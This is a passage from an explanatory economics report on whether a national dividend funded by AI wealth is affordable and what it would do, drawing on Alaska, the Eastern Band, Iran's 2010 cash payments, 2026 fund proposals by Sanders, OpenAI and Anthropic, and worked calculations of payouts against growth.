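Nearly all dividend recipients so far have belonged to a small group inside a much larger wage economy. Alaska has about 0.2 percent of the US population, and the Eastern Band has far less. If a whole country lived on the payment, most of the money would have to come from the recipients' own economy, and they would compete with one another for the same flats and land.

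### Whose money pays the dividend?

Casino profits and Alaska's investment income both come mostly from outside the community that shares them. If a tribe pays $7,000 a year to each of 14,000 members, its members can together buy $98 million more in cars, food and holidays each year without producing any of it.

Paying the same $7,000 to each of 340 million Americans would cost $2.4 trillion, about 7 percent of what the country produces in a year. Americans could import some of the goods they bought, but they would have to sell something or borrow to pay for them. The rest would come from the country's own output. Unless output grew, some people could consume more only if others consumed less. The government could bring this about openly by taxing profits or wages, or it could create the money and let rising prices reduce the value of everyone's savings.

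A country with leading AI companies would still receive some money from abroad, because those companies sell worldwide. But a country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI would have no such income unless it owned shares in the companies or taxed their sales. The AI fund that US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed would pay out $350 billion a year, about $1,000 for each American but only $43 for each person in the world.

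### Cheap goods and scarce land

If every family in a town has an extra $200 a month and wants more bread, the bakery bakes more loaves and the price hardly changes. But if they all want one of the town's 100 lakeside houses, still only 100 families get one, and the extra money goes to the sellers.

Studies of cash programmes in poorer countries have found both patterns. In the Kenyan trial by Egger and colleagues, large payments raised prices by only about 0.1 percent. But Deon Filmer and colleagues (2023) found that a Philippine programme raised the price of fresh, protein-rich foods such as eggs and fish, especially in villages where many families received payments. Fresh fish is harder for village shops to bring in from the city than rice. More young children in families that did not qualify were too short for their age, presumably because their parents could afford less of the protein-rich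 foods.

In rich countries, the largest concern is that rents will rise. Gabrielle Fack (2006) estimated that when France extended its housing benefit, each additional euro of benefit raised recipients' rents by 78 cents. A general dividend should have a smaller effect per dollar, because families can spend it on other things, but paying a whole country would still raise demand for housing everywhere at once.

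After automation, many goods could become much cheaper, including furniture, legal advice and perhaps the construction of homes. AI cannot produce more land in central London. Take a flat that rents for $1,500 a month, with invented figures for what the building and the land contribute:

rent now = $900 for the building + $600 for the land = $1,500

rent after automation = $300 for the building + $1,200 for the land = $1,500

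In this example, robots cut the cost of the building by two-thirds, but the tenant saves nothing because people who receive dividends bid up the price of the location.

Land might instead become less of a problem. Much of the demand for homes in San Francisco comes from people who want to work nearby. A family without jobs could move to a small town in Ohio, where land is cheap, although many families would want to stay near relatives or the sea. Governments could also allow taller buildings, or tax land and return the money to residents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that the United States fund a dividend partly from a yearly 2.5 percent tax on private land.

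### Does it matter if the neighbours get paid too?

The Eastern Band's payments raised members' incomes relative to those of their richer neighbours. Before the casino, American Indian households in the Great Smoky Mountains Study had about $22,800 a year, and the other households had about $35,800. The figures below compare the actual policy with an imaginary one that also paid the neighbours:

before the casino = $22,800 ÷ $35,800 = 64 percent of the neighbours' income

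$3,500 for the tribe's households only = $26,300 ÷ $35,800 = 73 percent

$3,500 for every household = $26,300 ÷ $39,300 = 67 percent

An equal payment to everyone doesn't change the order of incomes or the $13,000 gap between the two households, though it raises the poorer household's income by a larger percentage. Taxing higher incomes to fund the payment would narrow the dollar gap too.

If the benefits came only from catching up with other people, paying everyone would make nobody happier. Erzo Luttmer (2005) found that Americans with richer neighbours were less happy, and that a rise in the neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in one's own income. The evidence from cash programmes is less clear. In an earlier Kenyan trial, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found that people became less satisfied with their lives when their neighbours received money, though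 the effect faded and did not appear in other measures of wellbeing. Egger and colleagues found no such harm in their larger trial.

The Eastern Band studies cannot separate the two explanations, because eligible families gained money and rank together. If neighbours became anxious because recipients overtook them, the difference in adult anxiety between the two groups would overstate how much the dividend helped recipients. However, most of the neighbours were better off to begin with, and nobody has tested whether this happened.

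Alaska provides better evidence that the money itself matters. Almost everyone there receives the same dividend, so an unusually large one barely changes anyone's income rank. Yet larger dividends were associated with fewer underweight babies, fewer reports of child maltreatment and less obesity among three-year-olds. The evidence on home life in North Carolina also fits this explanation, since a parent who can pay the heating bill has less to worry about, regardless of what the neighbours earn.

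Rank probably matters more for success in school and at work. If an extra $3,500 lets one poor family hire a tutor, their daughter may win a university place that would otherwise go to someone else. If every family hires a tutor, the children may learn more, but the university still has the same number of places.

### Iran's national payment

Iran has come closest to testing a large payment on a whole country. Its government had long kept petrol, electricity and bread very cheap. In December 2010 it raised these prices sharply, with petrol going from 1,000 rials a litre to at least 4,000. It also began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month, or about $45 at the official exchange rate. More than 70 million people were soon receiving the payment, which was over a quarter of the median household's income, a much larger share than in North Carolina.

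Iranians largely funded these payments themselves by paying more for fuel and bread. A poor family without a car gained, because it received as much per person as a rich family that had been using far more cheap petrol. The World Bank estimates that the share of Iranians living on less than $5.50 a day fell from 13.1 percent in 2009 to 8.1 percent in 2013, and considers the payments the likely reason.

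Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, used surveys that followed households before and after the programme began. They found no general fall in work. Some young people with weak ties to the labour market worked less, while service workers seem to have worked more, perhaps because some used the money to expand a small business.

This is encouraging for a payment of that size, but the families' net gain was smaller than the payment. Suppose a family of four received $180 a month and paid $120 more for fuel and bread. It would be only $60 better off, so it would have much less reason to stop working than if it had gained the full $180. Because nearly everyone was eligible, the researchers also had no large group of similar Iranians without payments to compare with. The study covers only the programme's early period.

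Inflation soon reduced the payment's value, because the government kept it at 455,000 rials. Prices rose by roughly 20, 30 and 35 percent in the next three years:

value after three years = 1 ÷ (1.20 × 1.30 × 1.35) = 0.47

The payment had lost about half its purchasing power. By 2021 it was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate, and in 2022 the government introduced larger payments that depended on income. International sanctions and the collapse of the currency caused much of this inflation, so the episode does not show that a national dividend must raise prices so quickly. But the revenue from higher energy prices did not cover the full cost of the payments, and the government probably added to inflation by borrowing from the central bank to cover some of the gap. Raising the payment in line with prices would have protected recipients but required more revenue each year.

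### The 2026 proposals

In the United States, several politicians and AI companies have proposed sharing AI wealth in ways that resemble Alaska's dividend to varying degrees. The most ambitious bill is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies and put the shares in a public fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune 2026). Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay every American more than $1,000 a year at first.

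The press release names Alaska as a precedent, and the bill would copy its jointly owned fund and equal payments. The planned payout is 5 percent, the same share that Alaska's legislature withdraws, though Alaska spends most of that on government. But Alaska built its fund gradually from royalties on oil that the state owned, while Sanders would take shares from private owners all at once. Seven commissioners would vote those shares to block company decisions they considered harmful to the public. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warned in The Financial Express that a government with a stake in AI may care more about its investment than about protecting the public.

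The bill would be difficult to apply. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), it covers data centres, AI services and advanced robotics as well as companies that sell access to models. Businesses with other activities would have to separate those from their AI work, and a company that issued new shares to its employees would owe the government half of the additional equity.

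Alaska's fund also spreads its money across many kinds of assets, while this one would depend on a single industry. Sanders's office argues that companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury might owe nothing, but the fund would also lose value because it would own half the stock. If AI shares halved in value, a $1,000 dividend would become $500. One argument for accepting this risk is that AI shares might do badly when AI takes few jobs and people need the dividend less.

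In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to the plan quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. This is close to Alaska's model, but the plan leaves open how to raise the initial money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

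One source Altman has suggested elsewhere is a yearly tax, paid in shares, of 2.5 percent of the market value of companies above a certain size. If the fund sold none of these shares, it would own about 22 percent of the companies after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Quartz (July 2026), citing the Financial Times, described another version, in which major AI companies would each contribute 5 percent of their equity to a government fund modelled on Alaska's. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

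Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, announced its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in October 2026. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to the fund if stockholders approved. The board could add 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly.

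Anthropic's fund only slightly resembles Alaska's, because it does not promise anyone a regular payment. The company would own the fund through a limited-liability company (LLC), which can pay individuals more freely than a charity can. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that an LLC also has weaker disclosure rules and, unlike a private foundation, does not have to distribute 5 percent of its assets a year. Alaska residents can look up the rules for the dividend and apply, but Anthropic had not yet decided whom its fund would help.

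Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours government support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests long-term income support for a large part of the workforce, possibly through a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Like Alaska's dividend, this would pay people regularly, but the money would come mostly from taxes instead of a public investment fund. He also mentions giving everyone an investment account, which is closer to Alaska's shared ownership. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic 2026) lists basic income and AI wealth funds among possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, but does not yet advocate any of them.

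*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, proposes the largest payment. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* describes it as a citizen's dividend of $1 million per person by 2035, after AI has put many people out of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan is a proposal rather than a prediction. Like Alaska's dividend, the payment would give citizens a share of common wealth, but on a scale today's economy could not support.

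### How much could an AI fund pay?

The Sanders dividend is easy to check:

yearly payout = 5 percent × $7 trillion = $350 billion

payment per person = $350 billion ÷ 340 million = about $1,030

That is slightly less than the $1,200 Alaska paid in 2026. For comparison, the federal poverty line for a person living alone was $15,960 that year, and paying this to everyone would cost:

340 million × $15,960 = about $5.4 trillion a year

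This is about 17 percent of US output and slightly more than total federal revenue in 2025. The table applies the same 5 percent payout to funds of different sizes. The second row assumes that the companies covered by the Sanders bill are worth $14 trillion in total, twice his estimate for half of their stock. Anthropic's stake is valued at the $1.5 trillion the company was worth when its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

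| Fund | Assets | Yearly payout at 5 percent | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of large AI companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| 5 percent of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5 percent of Anthropic | $75 billion | $3.75 billion | $11 |
| Enough to pay everyone $15,960 | $109 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $15,960 |

Even the Sanders fund would need to be more than 15 times larger to pay everyone a poverty-line income. It would also need cash every year. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value in dividends, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per American. It would have to sell shares for the rest, which could lower their price and would gradually reduce the public's stake.

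The $5.4 trillion overstates how much the country would have to redistribute. An accountant who received $15,960 and paid $15,960 more in tax would add to the programme's cost without gaining or losing anything. The payment could also replace part of some existing benefits, such as state pensions. People who live together share costs, so the 2026 poverty line for a family of four was only $33,000, while four full payments would come to $63,840. Smaller payments for children would save several hundred billion dollars a year.

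Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and argues that replacing even a small fraction of this would soon cost more than an AI fund could provide. Replacing a tenth would take about $1.2 trillion a year, over three times the Sanders payout. But if AI does the same work for less, the wages that companies stop paying become profits or lower prices, so the money to support former workers may still exist, even if a fund that owns only AI companies receives little of it.

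### What faster growth would change

Economic growth would make a fixed payment much easier to afford. The table shows the share of US output needed to pay everyone $15,960 in today's money as output grows from $32 trillion a year, assuming the population stays the same.

| Yearly growth after inflation | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| 5 percent | 17% | 10% | 6% |
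| 10 percent | 17% | 7% | 3% |

If output grew 10 percent a year for 20 years, the payment would cost the country relatively little, but recipients would fall far behind. Output per person would rise from about $94,000 to $633,000, while someone living on the payment would still have $15,960. If the country kept spending 17 percent of output on the payment, each person would receive about $107,000.

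The $1 million dividend in Plan A needs much faster growth. Paying it to 340 million people would take $340 trillion, more than ten times current annual US output. Annual output would have to grow by about 30 percent a year from 2026 to 2035 to reach that sum. In the plan, 60 million AI agents work at 20 times human speed by 2033, equivalent to 1.2 billion people, or about seven times the US labour force. If AI could do that much useful work, such growth might be possible, but factories, energy and land could still limit it.

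A fund's value may not grow as fast as the economy. Investors already pay high prices for AI shares because they expect large profits. If those profits arrive as expected, the shares may earn only an ordinary return. If the $7 trillion fund grew 5 percent a year after inflation and after paying its dividends, it would take about 56 years to reach $109 trillion, compared with 15 years at 20 percent.

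Tax revenue could also lag behind output. Anthropic's framework points out that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so the government would collect a smaller share of the economy if income moved from workers to owners. With invented tax rates of 30 percent on labour and 15 percent on capital:

labour receives 60 percent of income: 0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 15 = 24 percent of output in tax

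labour receives 20 percent of income: 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 15 = 18 percent

The economy would have to grow by a third to keep revenue the same, before the government paid any dividend. Raising the tax on capital to 22.5 percent would restore the original 24 percent, provided owners did not move their profits abroad or invest less.

If competition led many AI companies to sell similar systems at close to cost, their customers would gain more than their shareholders, and a fund that owned AI shares would have little to distribute. The government could still tax consumption, land, or the profits of other businesses that AI had made more productive. A hospital that used cheap AI could charge its patients less, so people would need a smaller dividend to live well.
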